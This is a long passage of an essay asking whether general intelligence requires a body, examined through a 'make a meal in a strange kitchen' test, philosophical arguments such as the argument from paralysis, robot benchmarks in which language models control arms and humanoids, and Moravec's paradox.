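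Chalmers's conclusion is about thinking, which requires less than general intelligence. A being that could only prove theorems would be thinking, but it would be about as narrow as a chess program. So someone who holds the constitution claim can accept that pure thinkers are possible and reply that *general* intelligence includes the practical understanding they lack. The argument is also about what is possible in principle. Chalmers considers it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never develop the ability to think, so the acquisition claim may well be true of people even if it is false of some possible machine.

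Some of the more useful evidence about machines in his address is empirical. OpenAI tested a text-only version of GPT-4 and one that could also process images on standardised exams, and the two usually scored the same or nearly the same. Ellie Pavlick and colleagues found that models trained only on text about colours or spatial directions organise them internally in almost the same way as models also trained on images. These results count against the idea that lacking senses severely impairs a model in every area. But they don't measure physical skill, and one would expect text to be most useful for exam questions.

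Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, agree with Harnad that symbols need grounding but deny that grounding requires a physical body. They define intelligence as motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that an agent can have all four if it acts in a consistent environment, which can be digital, and sees the results. Their example is a language model that works on the internet, writes its own tools, and has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes, track which kind of work pays best, and do more of that. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets past the checks that websites use to block bots, but contributes no ideas.

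The example is a convincing picture of intelligence without a body, but a weaker rebuttal to someone who thinks general intelligence includes physical competence, because none of the four properties involves it. Ma and Narayanan allow that physical intuition may require a body, but say that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition, since an agent in a digital environment can reach its goals without it. An opponent would say that an agent without physical intuition isn't general. They also concede that AI will probably arise first through embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated world is hard to build. That is a little surprising, since most of the successes they cite, in chess, Go, protein structure and language, came from systems with no body.

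Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, had replied differently in 2009. He accepted that a robot that acts in the world must have a body, but regarded that as a tautology. He objected to the further claims that intelligence requires a particular type of body, or that all thinking is about sensing and moving. People born blind or without limbs can understand the same world as everyone else and discuss it in the same language. Anyone who argues that intelligence needs a body therefore has to specify which parts of the body it needs, and hands don't seem to be necessary.

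### Two verdicts from 2026

The acquisition claim still has serious supporters. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, proposes the hypothesis that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for creating generally intelligent agents. Its two main reasons are that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of animals such as chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with the more advanced behaviour of humans.

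Both are reasons to take bodies seriously, but neither comes close to proving that a body is necessary. All the agreed examples of general intelligence also breathe, descend from other living things and contain carbon, and few people would require those of an AGI. Ma and Narayanan make a similar point about survival, which they regard as just one difficult goal in a complicated environment. Fellous and colleagues call their view a hypothesis. They also say embodiment may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to "actual" general intelligence. That sounds more like the constitution claim, because it suggests that a bodiless system could behave intelligently in every respect and still lack actual general intelligence.

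They count a system as embodied if it is autonomous and exchanges signals with its surroundings through sensors and actuators, whether it is "physical, biological, or simulated". A character that learned to move about in a realistic computer simulation would therefore qualify, even if it never acted in the physical world. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as presence in the physical world, so the character would not qualify under their definition. The two papers make opposite headline claims, but in this case they could differ only in whether they call the character embodied.

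In a July 2026 paper, Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, lists embodiment among 23 proposed requirements for general intelligence. The paper surveys arguments from AI, anthropology, law and economics and reports no new experiments. Bakshi finds good evidence that bodily experience shapes human concepts. For example, English speakers talk about "grasping" an idea, and patients who have lost certain bodily signals make worse decisions even when their logic is intact. But he writes that the strong claim that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence "goes beyond the available evidence". He instead defends the moderate claim that embodied experience provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot.

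This seems the fairer reading of the evidence, but it fits poorly with his own method. One of his rules is to keep a requirement only if *any* general intelligence would need it, and it is hard to see how embodiment meets that rule after the concession. The results on colours and directions that Chalmers cites are also a difficulty for the moderate claim, because language alone produced much the same structure as language with images.

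Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Engineers usually take a model already trained on text and images from the internet and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Bakshi calls this a "developmental inversion", because a child handles cups long before learning the word "cup", while the robot learns the word first. If the order matters as much as he suggests, a robot trained this way could cook well in any kitchen and still lack the bodily foundation that the acquisition claim requires. Passing the kitchen test would then not show that a robot meets the requirement of the theory meant to justify the test.

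### The argument from paralysis

In a February 2026 comment article in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that current language models already have general intelligence. One objection they answer is that the models have no bodies. They point to Stephen Hawking, who "interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech" with no loss of intelligence. They also imagine an alien that communicates by radio and a brain kept alive in a vat, and conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence". A reader quotes the whole paragraph in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers.

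They give this only a few sentences. Spelled out, the argument from paralysis is:

1. Some people who cannot move are generally intelligent.
2. If performing physical tasks were necessary for general intelligence, nobody who couldn't perform them would be generally intelligent.
3. Therefore performing physical tasks is not necessary for general intelligence.

The argument is valid, and Hawking's case is enough to support it, since nobody seriously thinks he stopped being generally intelligent when he became physically unable to cook. The alien and the brain in a vat add less support because they rely on our intuitions about things nobody has met. We may also consider the brain intelligent only because we assume it came from a person.

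This refutes the control claim if "able to control a body" means being able to do it now, with the body one has. It does not refute the other two claims. Hawking learned about the world as an able-bodied child and was 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness, so he is not a counterexample to the acquisition claim. He also had a living body, with eyes and ears, which is all that the constitution claim requires. Will Conner, the reader who quoted the paragraph, objects to comparing Hawking to a brain in a vat because Hawking was an embodied human being who made his own decisions. Conner adds that people who think bodies matter usually care about getting feedback from the environment and adapting to it, which Hawking also did.

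Another reader, Daniel Story, thinks the argument conflicts with the definition it starts from. Chen and colleagues informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then accuse people who require a body of an "anthropocentric bias", although a definition based on human abilities is already anthropocentric. If motor control is a cognitive ability, as Story believes, the alien on the radio lacks one of ours. But because the definition says "almost all", the alien might still qualify. Chen and colleagues also point out, in an article by Erika Johnson for their university, that an octopus can control its eight arms independently and humans can't, yet we don't think less of human intelligence for it. Humans can cook, however, so the octopus example doesn't settle whether a machine could be generally intelligent without that ability.

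The argument also depends on moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply to the *Nature* article, criticises Chen and colleagues for shifting between the two. The difference matters under Karpathy's definition, on which an AGI can do any economically valuable task. Hawking could not have worked as a cook. Someone who accepts that definition can agree that he was generally intelligent and still refuse to call a machine an AGI until it cooks, because they use the label for machines that can do a certain range of work. The argument from paralysis defeats the kitchen test as a theory of intelligence, but people can still include cooking in their definition of AGI.

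Several critics of Chen and colleagues make arguments that don't depend on the body. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, as when pigeons learn to pick out photographs with people in them without forming anything like our idea of a person. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on the Daily Nous article, points out that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. If these objections succeed, they also count against the kitchen test, because a robot could in principle cook from an enormous table of stored movements.

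### What the best reply saves

A defender of physical requirements can answer that Hawking is the wrong comparison for a machine that has only processed text, because he had a body to learn with. He knew what it was like to carry something hot, and he could presumably have told a helper that the pan was too full or that the toast was burning. His illness took away his control of his muscles but not this understanding, which a text-only system may never have had.

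This reply saves the acquisition claim from the argument. It fits the version of the sensory view that Chalmers examines, which holds that a thinker must have had the ability to sense at some time but need not have it now. It also saves a requirement that a general intelligence *understand* physical action, even if it cannot perform any.

Some people have had very little control over their movements since birth, and some of them are plainly generally intelligent. Practice at handling objects therefore can't be essential, even for humans, which casts doubt on the claim that general intelligence requires having had a body to learn with. It could still be true that a person must at least have been able to see, hear or feel. Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked every sense from birth, so human cases can't refute this weaker claim.

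It is also unclear why a system's past should matter to whether it is intelligent. Chalmers mentions a hypothetical being that has just come into existence and has never had senses, but is otherwise exactly like a thinker who has lost all of theirs. Some theorists deny that this being could think, even though it would have the same internal structure as the thinker and produce the same answers. Software offers a much more realistic case, because engineers can copy a trained system in minutes, and the new copy has never learned anything for itself. If the copy is as intelligent as the original, learning through a body matters only as a way to get the right structure, and another way of getting it would work equally well.

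The reply supports a requirement to understand cooking, but not the original kitchen test, which demands a cooked meal. Hawking could meet the requirement to understand cooking by talking, and perhaps a machine with no body could too. The machine would be harder to judge. A person who explains well how to bone a chicken has usually done it or watched it closely. We can't assume the same of a machine, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unlike ours.

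The reply can also support a conditional requirement that a generally intelligent system be able to learn to cook if given a suitable body and time to practise. Paralysis doesn't refute this version of the control claim, because Hawking could presumably have learned to cook with a working body. Researchers couldn't test that by giving him one, but they can connect a machine to a capable robot and see whether it learns. If it does, its earlier failure was due to lacking a suitable body, as Hawking's was. If it doesn't, its failure can no longer be explained by comparison with paralysis, unless the robot's hands were at fault. Checking that requires experiments that separate planning from movement.

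## Does failing in a kitchen show a lack of intelligence or a lack of hands?

A robot that ruins an omelette may have failed for any of four reasons:

- *Planning*: it mistook the sugar for the salt, or forgot to heat the pan. Planning here includes recognising things and remembering where they are.
- *Motor control*: it chose the right action but did it badly, for example by squeezing the egg until it burst.
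- *Hardware*: no program could have made that body do the job, perhaps because its fingers were too smooth to hold a wet bowl.
- *The kitchen*: the pan was on a shelf that suits an adult, and the robot is the height of a child.

Failures caused by bad planning are the clearest sign of limited intelligence, while those caused by bad hardware are almost no evidence of it. Failures of motor control are harder to classify. We can rarely identify the cause from one spoiled omelette, but experiments can narrow it down by having an AI direct a person's body or a person control a robot's.

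| | Human body | Robot body |
|---|---|---|
| **Human mind** | A person cooks as usual | A person operates a robot by remote control |
| **Machine mind** | An AI tells a person what to do | An AI operates a robot |

A person supplies the motor control both when following an AI's instructions and when operating a robot. Suppose an AI can use someone's photos to talk them through making an omelette, and a person can make one by operating a particular robot, but the AI can't make one with that robot. The AI's planning, the robot's hardware and the kitchen were each good enough in a successful attempt, so the problem is probably the AI's motor control. This isn't quite certain, because the robot's cameras might show the AI less than the photos did.

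### An AI with human hands

Phil, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, wondered whether a language model could make coffee in an unfamiliar home if he did the physical work. He stood inside the front door of his London flat and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, to guide him through making a cup. He sent photos of what was in front of him, followed simple directions, and asked for clarification when an instruction was too advanced.

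Claude sent him to the living room, the bathroom and a bedroom before it found the kitchen. It then mistook a saucepan for a kettle, a Thermos mug for a French press, and cocoa powder for instant coffee. It caught the cocoa mistake because it had asked for a photo of the jar before going on, and it found the coffee on the same shelf. It never found the real kettle, which was on a counter it hadn't asked to see, so it settled for boiling water in the saucepan.

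The stove caused more trouble. When Phil said he could hear gas but see no flame, Claude immediately told him to turn it off, then had him light the burner with a lighter. But Claude misidentified which burner the pan was on, so Phil lit the back right one when the pan was on the front right. Claude then said the water was heating up, and Phil eventually moved the pan himself. He got a mug of black instant coffee, which was "perfectly okay" after he added milk and sugar without Claude's help.

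A commenter on the post counted three mistakes that Claude couldn't have recovered from without human help: getting lost between rooms, confusing the burners, and pointing out milk bottles that were probably something else. The commenter used these to estimate Claude's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with 50% probability. An experienced person might need 7 minutes to make coffee in a strange house, so three mistakes is a rate of one every 2.3 minutes. If mistakes occur at random at that rate, the chance of working for t minutes without one is e^(−t/2.3), which falls to a half at t = 2.3 × ln 2, or about 1.6 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 33 seconds to 8 minutes.

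The interval is wide because this was one informal trial in one flat, and the count depends on how strict the judge is. But Phil's hands worked throughout, so the mistakes must have had another cause. In most of them, Claude failed to recognise an object or lost track of where things were. Claude also tended to rely on what it had already seen. For example, it gave up on the kettle when a person would have looked around.

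Another commenter repeated the trial with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and reported no real mistakes. The commenter's flat was smaller and tidier, which may have helped, but Claude Opus 4.5 did worse there, so the flat can't fully explain the better result. Other commenters pointed out that Sonnet 4.5 had unusually weak vision for a leading model. The original trial may therefore have shown a flaw in one model that others had already largely overcome.

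A useful comparison would have been a person giving the instructions from the same photos. One commenter, who does technical support for industrial equipment, thought a moderately skilled person would beat Claude by less than one might expect. He had once spent 20 minutes helping someone over voice and video before discovering that a network cable was missing. Phil walked past the kitchen door between two photos and would have noticed it if he had been looking for himself. If a human instructor would also have sent him to the bathroom, that mistake is weak evidence of low intelligence.

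In another way, the set-up made the job too easy, because Phil already knew how to carry out physical tasks. A person can follow "Add 1-2 teaspoons" without further instruction, but a robot has to work out how to find the spoon, grip it at a workable angle, push it into the granules and carry it level to the mug. An AI could direct a person perfectly without being able to control a robot through these steps.

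Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, tried to separate planning from physical skill by using a very simple robot. In its Butter-Bench test, a language model controls what is essentially a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, according to TIME's newsletter In the Loop. The robot can move, rotate, dock with its charger, take photos and send people messages, and it has to fetch a block of butter from another room. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, and the best success rate was 40%, according to 3DTested.

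Poor dexterity cannot explain that result. It suggests that language models in 2025 would have fallen some way short of passing the coffee test even with perfect hands. But these models are now old, and the repeat with Gemini 3 gives some reason to expect that newer ones would do better.

### A person with robot hands

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, tests the hardware. If someone can cook a dish this way, the robot's body and the kitchen are good enough for that dish. If an AI spoils the same dish with the same robot, its planning or control must be at fault.

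Devanthro, a robotics company, sells a telepresence robot called Robody. The operator wears a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, and the robot's hands copy the operator's hand movements. The company reports a delay of under 200 milliseconds on ordinary home internet, and says someone in Shenzhen has operated a Robody in Munich, more than 9,000 km away. It also lists preparing meals in a real home kitchen among the robot's everyday tasks. These claims are the manufacturer's publicity, and a short demonstration may leave out failed attempts. But if a person operating the robot prepared even one of those meals, the robot's hands were good enough to make it.

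The evidence for housework is better documented. For *BEHAVIOR ROBOT SUITE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built JoyLo, a rig that lets a person control a robot's whole body. They chose household activities that require two hands working together, accurate movement around the home, and a long reach. They recorded people doing these activities through the robot, then trained a neural network to imitate the recordings. Any robot trained this way can be compared with a human, because someone first had to do the task using the same robot body.

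KIOS's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025) describes the procedure at Stanford on a smaller scale. Moo Jin Kim, a graduate student, trained a model to control a pair of robot arms with pincers. An operator uses joysticks to "puppeteer" the arms through a task 50 or 100 times, after which the model can repeat it alone. When a reporter typed a request for a scoop of trail mix with green sweets and nuts, the arms moved jerkily and very slowly. The operator had used the same arms in training, so anything the operator had done better was due to control.

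Brooks notes that the dominant form of robot hand is still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. These pincers are far less capable than human hands, yet people can do a surprising amount with them, as they can while wearing oven gloves. So poor hands may rule out some dishes, such as those with fiddly pastry, but they are a weak explanation for failing at all of them.

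The argument doesn't work as well in reverse. If a person can't cook through a robot, the hardware may be inadequate, but the remote control may also be at fault. The operator might not feel how hard the robot is gripping, or its elbow might bend the wrong way. LeRobot's *Unfolding Robotics*, about a project to teach a robot to fold clothes, calls part of this problem the "teleop gap". The team chose arms that move like human ones partly to reduce this gap. They also found that a cheap 3D-printed control rig worked better than an expensive one, although the robot was equally capable with both.

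A robot that can cook under a human operator's control may still be too fragile to learn to cook by trial and error. In Quanta Magazine (2026), Sangbae Kim of MIT explains why researchers struggled for years to teach robots to walk this way. With conventional motors, the robot "just breaks" when it makes a mistake, whereas his springier motors let it survive. Kim credits the learning method with solving much of the problem of walking on two legs, but calls the hardware "the enabler". In a kitchen, a careful operator might never drop a pan on the robot's wrist, while a machine learning from scratch might do so repeatedly. If it failed to learn, the cause would be partly its hardware, even though that hardware had passed the teleoperation test.

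### An AI with ready-made movements

Some experiments give the AI a robot and supply the motor control separately. *HumanCLAW* (2026), which tests whether AI models can act through a body, expresses the division as two functions:

(s, c) = H(p, o, h)

movement = G(x, s, c)

H is the decision step. It takes an instruction p, such as finding a sofa and sitting on it, the current camera image o, and a short written history h of earlier decisions and their results. It returns a skill s and a number c that adjusts the skill, such as how far to walk. G then turns s and c into less than a second of movement, starting from the body's current state x, and the cycle repeats with a new image. G's movements are meant to be reliable without further training, so a failure to reach the sofa is mainly evidence about H.

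*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) applied a similar division to a real kitchen. The robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, made the decisions. Humanoids commonly use a language model to reason, a vision-language-action model (VLA) to turn its conclusions into commands, and a controller to coordinate the joints. The team from Stanford and Caltech wanted to know whether a good enough language model could do without the VLA and choose directly from a library of skills.

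The system works in five steps:

1. *Explore.* The robot gets an instruction to explore the kitchen, which it has not seen before. Astra chooses where to go and look, while cameras and a laser scanner record the room.
2. *Build a copy.* Astra uses the recordings to construct a three-dimensional model of the kitchen in simulation software. Together with saved images, this serves as a memory of things that are out of view.
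3. *Choose an action.* Given a task, Astra picks a skill and a target. The five skills are walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of a drawer.
4. *Move.* Existing software works out how to carry out the skill. The Berliner Zeitung reports that a gaming laptop does the calculations for the arm.
5. *Check.* If a grasp fails, the robot tries another grip or stands somewhere else. If that fails too, Astra hears about it and changes the plan.

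In one task, the robot had to gather the coffee bags on the kitchen island and throw away the cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In the other, a person asked for forgotten medicine without saying where it was. Astra used the saved images to choose which drawer to try. The robot opened it with its right hand, gave the person the medicine, and threw out a spoiled carton with its left.

Sonnet 4.5 lost track of which doors it had tried in Phil's flat. HomeBody avoided this problem by mapping the room first. The map helps considerably, but Astra built it, so at least part of the credit for using it belongs to the model.

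According to the Berliner Zeitung, the researchers acknowledge that the robot stands still between actions while Astra is processing, that the motors in its fingers overheat during long use, and that building the simulated kitchen takes time and money. Most of the videos are sped up, in places by a factor of 14. The team had shown only two tasks in a single laboratory kitchen, and a video of a success doesn't show how often the robot fails.

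HomeBody also did no cooking. Its five skills don't include cutting, pouring or stirring, so the robot couldn't have made an omelette however good the plan. Its makers can add new skills, but somebody has to develop each one. The experiment does support the claim that by late 2026 an AI could plan a simple chore in a kitchen it had never seen. That makes a lack of understanding a less plausible explanation for failing in a kitchen than it was a year earlier.

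### The same model with different controls

Another way to find the fault is to keep the AI model and change how it controls the robot. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind at Anthropic, with a range of language models and robot bodies, most of them simulated. In one set of tests, the models moved a robot arm in kitchen-like scenes, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. When a model had to specify each movement of the gripper, it completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks, depending on the model. It did far better when it supervised a VLA that produced the movements.

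Speed can't explain the poor results with direct control, because the researchers paused the simulation while the model generated its output. Without the pause, speed would have been a serious problem for the legged robots in the study, which need about 83 commands a second for real-time control. The models could produce only one every two and a half to five seconds.

Supervision by a language model also lowered the VLA's scores on tasks it could already do alone. Older language models interfered so much that the VLA lost most of its performance, while the best recent ones lowered it only a little and could help with tasks the VLA couldn't do alone. Berman and colleagues conclude that a model's score depends as much on the body and the controls as on the model itself. This makes it hard to judge intelligence by a robot's performance, since the same model can look capable or hopeless in different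 setups.

Direct control improved soon afterwards. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that Astra, unlike earlier general-purpose models, is good at choosing exact gripper positions itself. But it still has to stop for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, which is too slow for most tasks. In a kitchen, such pauses would be fine before chopping a carrot but could let caramel burn.

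The organisation RoboCurve tests AI models on physical robots. According to its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could do simple tasks with a pair of robot arms and sometimes beat specialised robot models. In later RoboCurve trials, which the Berliner Zeitung reports third-hand, Astra used two arms to put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 8 times. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it can't come from the hardware if both used the same arms. On a trickier task, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts.

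RoboCurve then kept both the model and the arms, and changed the software between them. The new tools let Astra adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, gives the results for standing three bottles upright:

| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
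| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

With only ten attempts, the improvement in the success rate is uncertain, but a fourfold gain in speed is hard to dismiss. Someone who saw only the original version would have underestimated what Astra could do with those arms. A failure in a kitchen may likewise disappear when an engineer improves the connection without making the machine more intelligent.

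The opposite experiment gives many models the same body. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had nine of them control a simulated G1, with separate software to keep it balanced. All nine got full marks for finding their way through a warehouse without moving the packages, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports that grasping was a persistent problem, and that every successful attempt to shelve a box involved pressing it between the palms.

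Nine models failed at the same point with the same hands. The hands may be the cause, or the models may share a weakness because they learned from similar data. A person operating the simulated robot through the same controls would help to show which. If the person got the laundry in, the hands would not be what stopped the models.

### Is motor control part of intelligence?

These experiments often point to motor control as the cause of failure, which would count against a machine's intelligence only if motor control is part of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out of their definition of AGI because they are measuring the mind and not its actuators. On this view, actuators are accessories to the mind, so their failures don't count against its intelligence.

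The view that failing in a kitchen shows a lack of hands is right about actuators but doesn't cover motor control. If a person can crack an egg with a robot's pincers and an AI can't, the problem is the robot's software, which does the job of the person's brain and nervous system. So anyone who wants to exclude motor control from the requirements for AGI needs a better reason than the quality of the hardware.

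Marcus has long argued that the human mind consists of many different mechanisms, not one all-purpose learner. If so, there is no central faculty of intelligence that the others serve, and movement has as good a claim to be part of intelligence as vision or memory. This helps explain why he chose a competent cook as a test, since cooking uses many of these mechanisms at once. But someone still has to decide which of them an AGI must have.

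There is some evidence that planning and fine control are separate abilities in machines. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looks at Astra's results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra excelled at tasks that needed "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, and struggled with ones that needed precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised robot models had the opposite pattern. Astra briefly had the highest average, but a few more precision tasks might have put another model first.

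An ability can be separate from the others and still be one of the things that make a mind general. Memory is separable from reasoning, since people can lose much of one and keep the other, but Hendrycks and colleagues include both. So when Chen and colleagues leave out motor skill because it is separable from general intelligence, their conclusion doesn't follow.

A better reason for excluding motor control is that creatures with very little general intelligence have plenty of it. A housefly, for example, can land upside down on a ceiling. People also control most of their movements without thinking, and can't explain how they do it. Much of what a robot lacks in a kitchen may be closer to the fly's skill than to what we normally call understanding. In a separate test by Artificial Analysis, seven models broke a dish at least once even though they had been told it was fragile, because they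 couldn't grip it gently enough.

However, cooking requires people to learn new movements, such as flipping a pancake, and to adapt them when the pan is heavier than usual. Flies do little of this. Being able to learn motor skills is more plausibly part of general intelligence than having any particular one, and the argument from paralysis doesn't count against it.

Berman and colleagues tested something close to this ability by giving language models four hours, a graphics processor and a simulator to train their own controllers for legged robots. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced the most competent controllers. Several models could also write a program that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, but no model got a humanoid robot to stand up from a collapsed position. So language models have begun to acquire motor skills for themselves, though these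 skills are still far below what cooking requires.

### Kitchens built for people

The fourth possible fault is the kitchen itself. Worktops are at adult waist height, handles fit human fingers, and jar labels are made for human eyes. Many people therefore object that the kitchen test measures how closely a machine resembles a person. Engineers automated washing up by building a dishwasher, which sprays hot water around a closed box and does the job better than a robot holding a sponge. A robot vacuum cleaner is also much easier to build than a humanoid that can push any vacuum cleaner. An intelligent system would look for this kind of shortcut, but the kitchen test rules it out.

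This is a strong objection to treating the human way of doing a chore as the only intelligent one, but it is less persuasive as a defence of today's machines. People invented the dishwasher, so the intelligence in its design is theirs. If an AI redesigned a kitchen so that simple machines could cook in it, that would be impressive evidence of general intelligence, and it would be unreasonable to discount it because no robot had used a frying pan. An AI that cooks only in a kitchen that engineers have rebuilt for it has shown much less intelligence.

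A dishwasher also needs somebody to scrape the plates, load them so that the water reaches each one, and put them away. Laurente-Ticong reports that in Artificial Analysis's simulation, the nine models put only five dishes in the rack in 90 trials. Engineers could design around that as well, perhaps with plates that never leave a standard tray, but each such change narrows the range of homes where the machine is useful.

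The word "arbitrary" in Marcus's test matters because people can cook in places that nobody designed for them, such as a campsite or a holiday flat with one blunt knife and no colander. They use a lid to drain the pasta. It is reasonable to expect a general intelligence to improvise like this, and doing so doesn't require a human shape. A fair test could allow a robot any body and any tools it can carry, as long as nobody adapts the kitchen for it.

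Even so, the results would need careful interpretation. A human chef would do very badly in a kitchen built for robots, with worktops near the ceiling, unlabelled containers that identify themselves by radio, and an oven with no knobs, but we would not conclude that she was unintelligent. Nor should we conclude that about a robot because it can't reach the top shelf. But not every failure can be excused this way. In the coffee trial, Claude mistook the cocoa for coffee even though Phil's body fitted his kitchen perfectly.

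## Why is an unfamiliar kitchen hard for a robot?

Most adults could make an omelette in a stranger's kitchen, but very few could prove a new theorem. For machines, theorems have turned out to be easier. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of reversal, now called Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible".

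### Is Moravec's paradox true?

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes Moravec's evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors had about a billion years to get good at sensing and moving, and we use these skills without noticing. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec thought it isn't especially difficult in itself and feels hard only because we haven't mastered it yet.

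Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, finds a skill's age an important but inadequate explanation, because communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that the skill must also have mattered a great deal to survival and reproduction, so that natural selection kept improving it. Seeing and grasping meet this condition. He also notes that the genome is much too small to store the skills themselves. He estimates that it holds about 400 megabytes, while the connections in a brain hold about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. So evolution must mostly have improved how the brain learns, and each child still has to learn skills such as using a spoon.

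A rival explanation of the paradox is that machines had plenty of text to learn from but almost no recordings of movement. The robotics company Physical Intelligence (unrelated to the Shanghai team of that name) gives this explanation in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). People don't post instructions for moving your arm to scrub a greasy pan, because they already know how and couldn't put it into words. Even an expert's instructions for playing the violin are only a starting point for practice.

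The two explanations fit together well, since people don't write down the skills that evolution made automatic. But if missing data is the main problem, robots should improve quickly once somebody records enough movement, whereas more recordings will help less if the brain's advantage is mostly a better way of learning.

Computer vision gives some support to the more optimistic view. Sight is as old as any skill Moravec had in mind, and researchers used to cite it as an example of his paradox. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics chips made object recognition much better. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the *Fact checking* essay, adds that most of the scientific ideas behind this breakthrough existed before Moravec published his book.

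Narayanan also doubts that the paradox is true. Nobody has tested it by taking a fair sample of tasks and comparing how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers tend to avoid tasks that are boringly easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ, so the two kinds of difficulty look opposed. A forum post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, similarly argues that we forget the cases that turned out as we expected.

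This objection is persuasive against the paradox as a general law. It is much weaker against the narrower observation that cooking has stayed hard for machines while a lot of desk work has become easy, because that observation doesn't depend on how anyone samples tasks. Narayanan does undermine the inference from "robotics has been hard for sixty years" to "robotics will stay hard", which he calls false comfort. To judge how long the difficulty will last, we need to know what it consists of.

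### One omelette in a strange kitchen

A recipe for an omelette takes up a few lines because it leaves out everything a cook can see or feel. A robot in an unseen kitchen has to find out most of it:

1. *Get the pan.* It may be in a drawer, on a hook, in the oven or dirty in the sink. The robot has to learn which way each door opens, and which of several pans the egg won't stick to.
2. *Get the ingredients.* The butter is behind something, and the salt is in a jar with no label, next to the sugar.
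3. *Turn on the hob.* It might have knobs, a touch panel with a child lock, or a gas ring that needs a match. If it is an induction hob, some pans won't work on it.
4. *Crack the eggs.* The robot has to find out how hard to tap, and whether any shell fell in.
5. *Beat them.* There may be no whisk, in which case it has to notice that a fork would do.
6. *Melt the butter.* How fast does this ring heat this pan? Foaming butter is ready, and brown butter is nearly too late.
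7. *Cook the egg.* The robot has to watch how quickly the edges set, and feel or see whether the underside has stuck.
8. *Fold it.* The middle must be firm enough to hold together, and the spatula thin enough to slide underneath.
9. *Serve it.* The robot needs a plate, a free surface to put it on, somewhere safe for the hot pan, and confirmation that the hob is off.

A robot could learn where many things are by looking around the room first, as HomeBody's robot did. But it can find out how fast a hob ring heats up or whether an egg has stuck to the pan only by acting and watching the result, and the answers change within seconds.

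In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues trained a robot on data from tidying spice racks in several rented homes. In a kitchen missing from that data, it succeeded 32% of the time. The team then added three hours of recordings of people doing the job in that kitchen with cameras on their heads and wrists. Success rose to 71% without any new robot data, so a good part of the original failure came from the robot's unfamiliarity with the kitchen rather than from any weakness in its arms.

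The improvement also meant that the kitchen was no longer new to the robot. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a household robot heated chicken in a model apartment in Wuhan after less than a month of training on site. A human guest could get to know the kitchen by opening cupboards for a few minutes.

### Eggs, oil and the sense of touch

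Dexterity is the skilled handling of objects by controlling contact and force, and cooking involves some of the household objects that are hardest to handle. A robot holding an egg has only a small margin between dropping it and breaking it. A film of oil on a handle changes how hard the robot has to grip. A half-set omelette has no fixed shape to plan around, and steam can fog the camera when the robot most needs to see.

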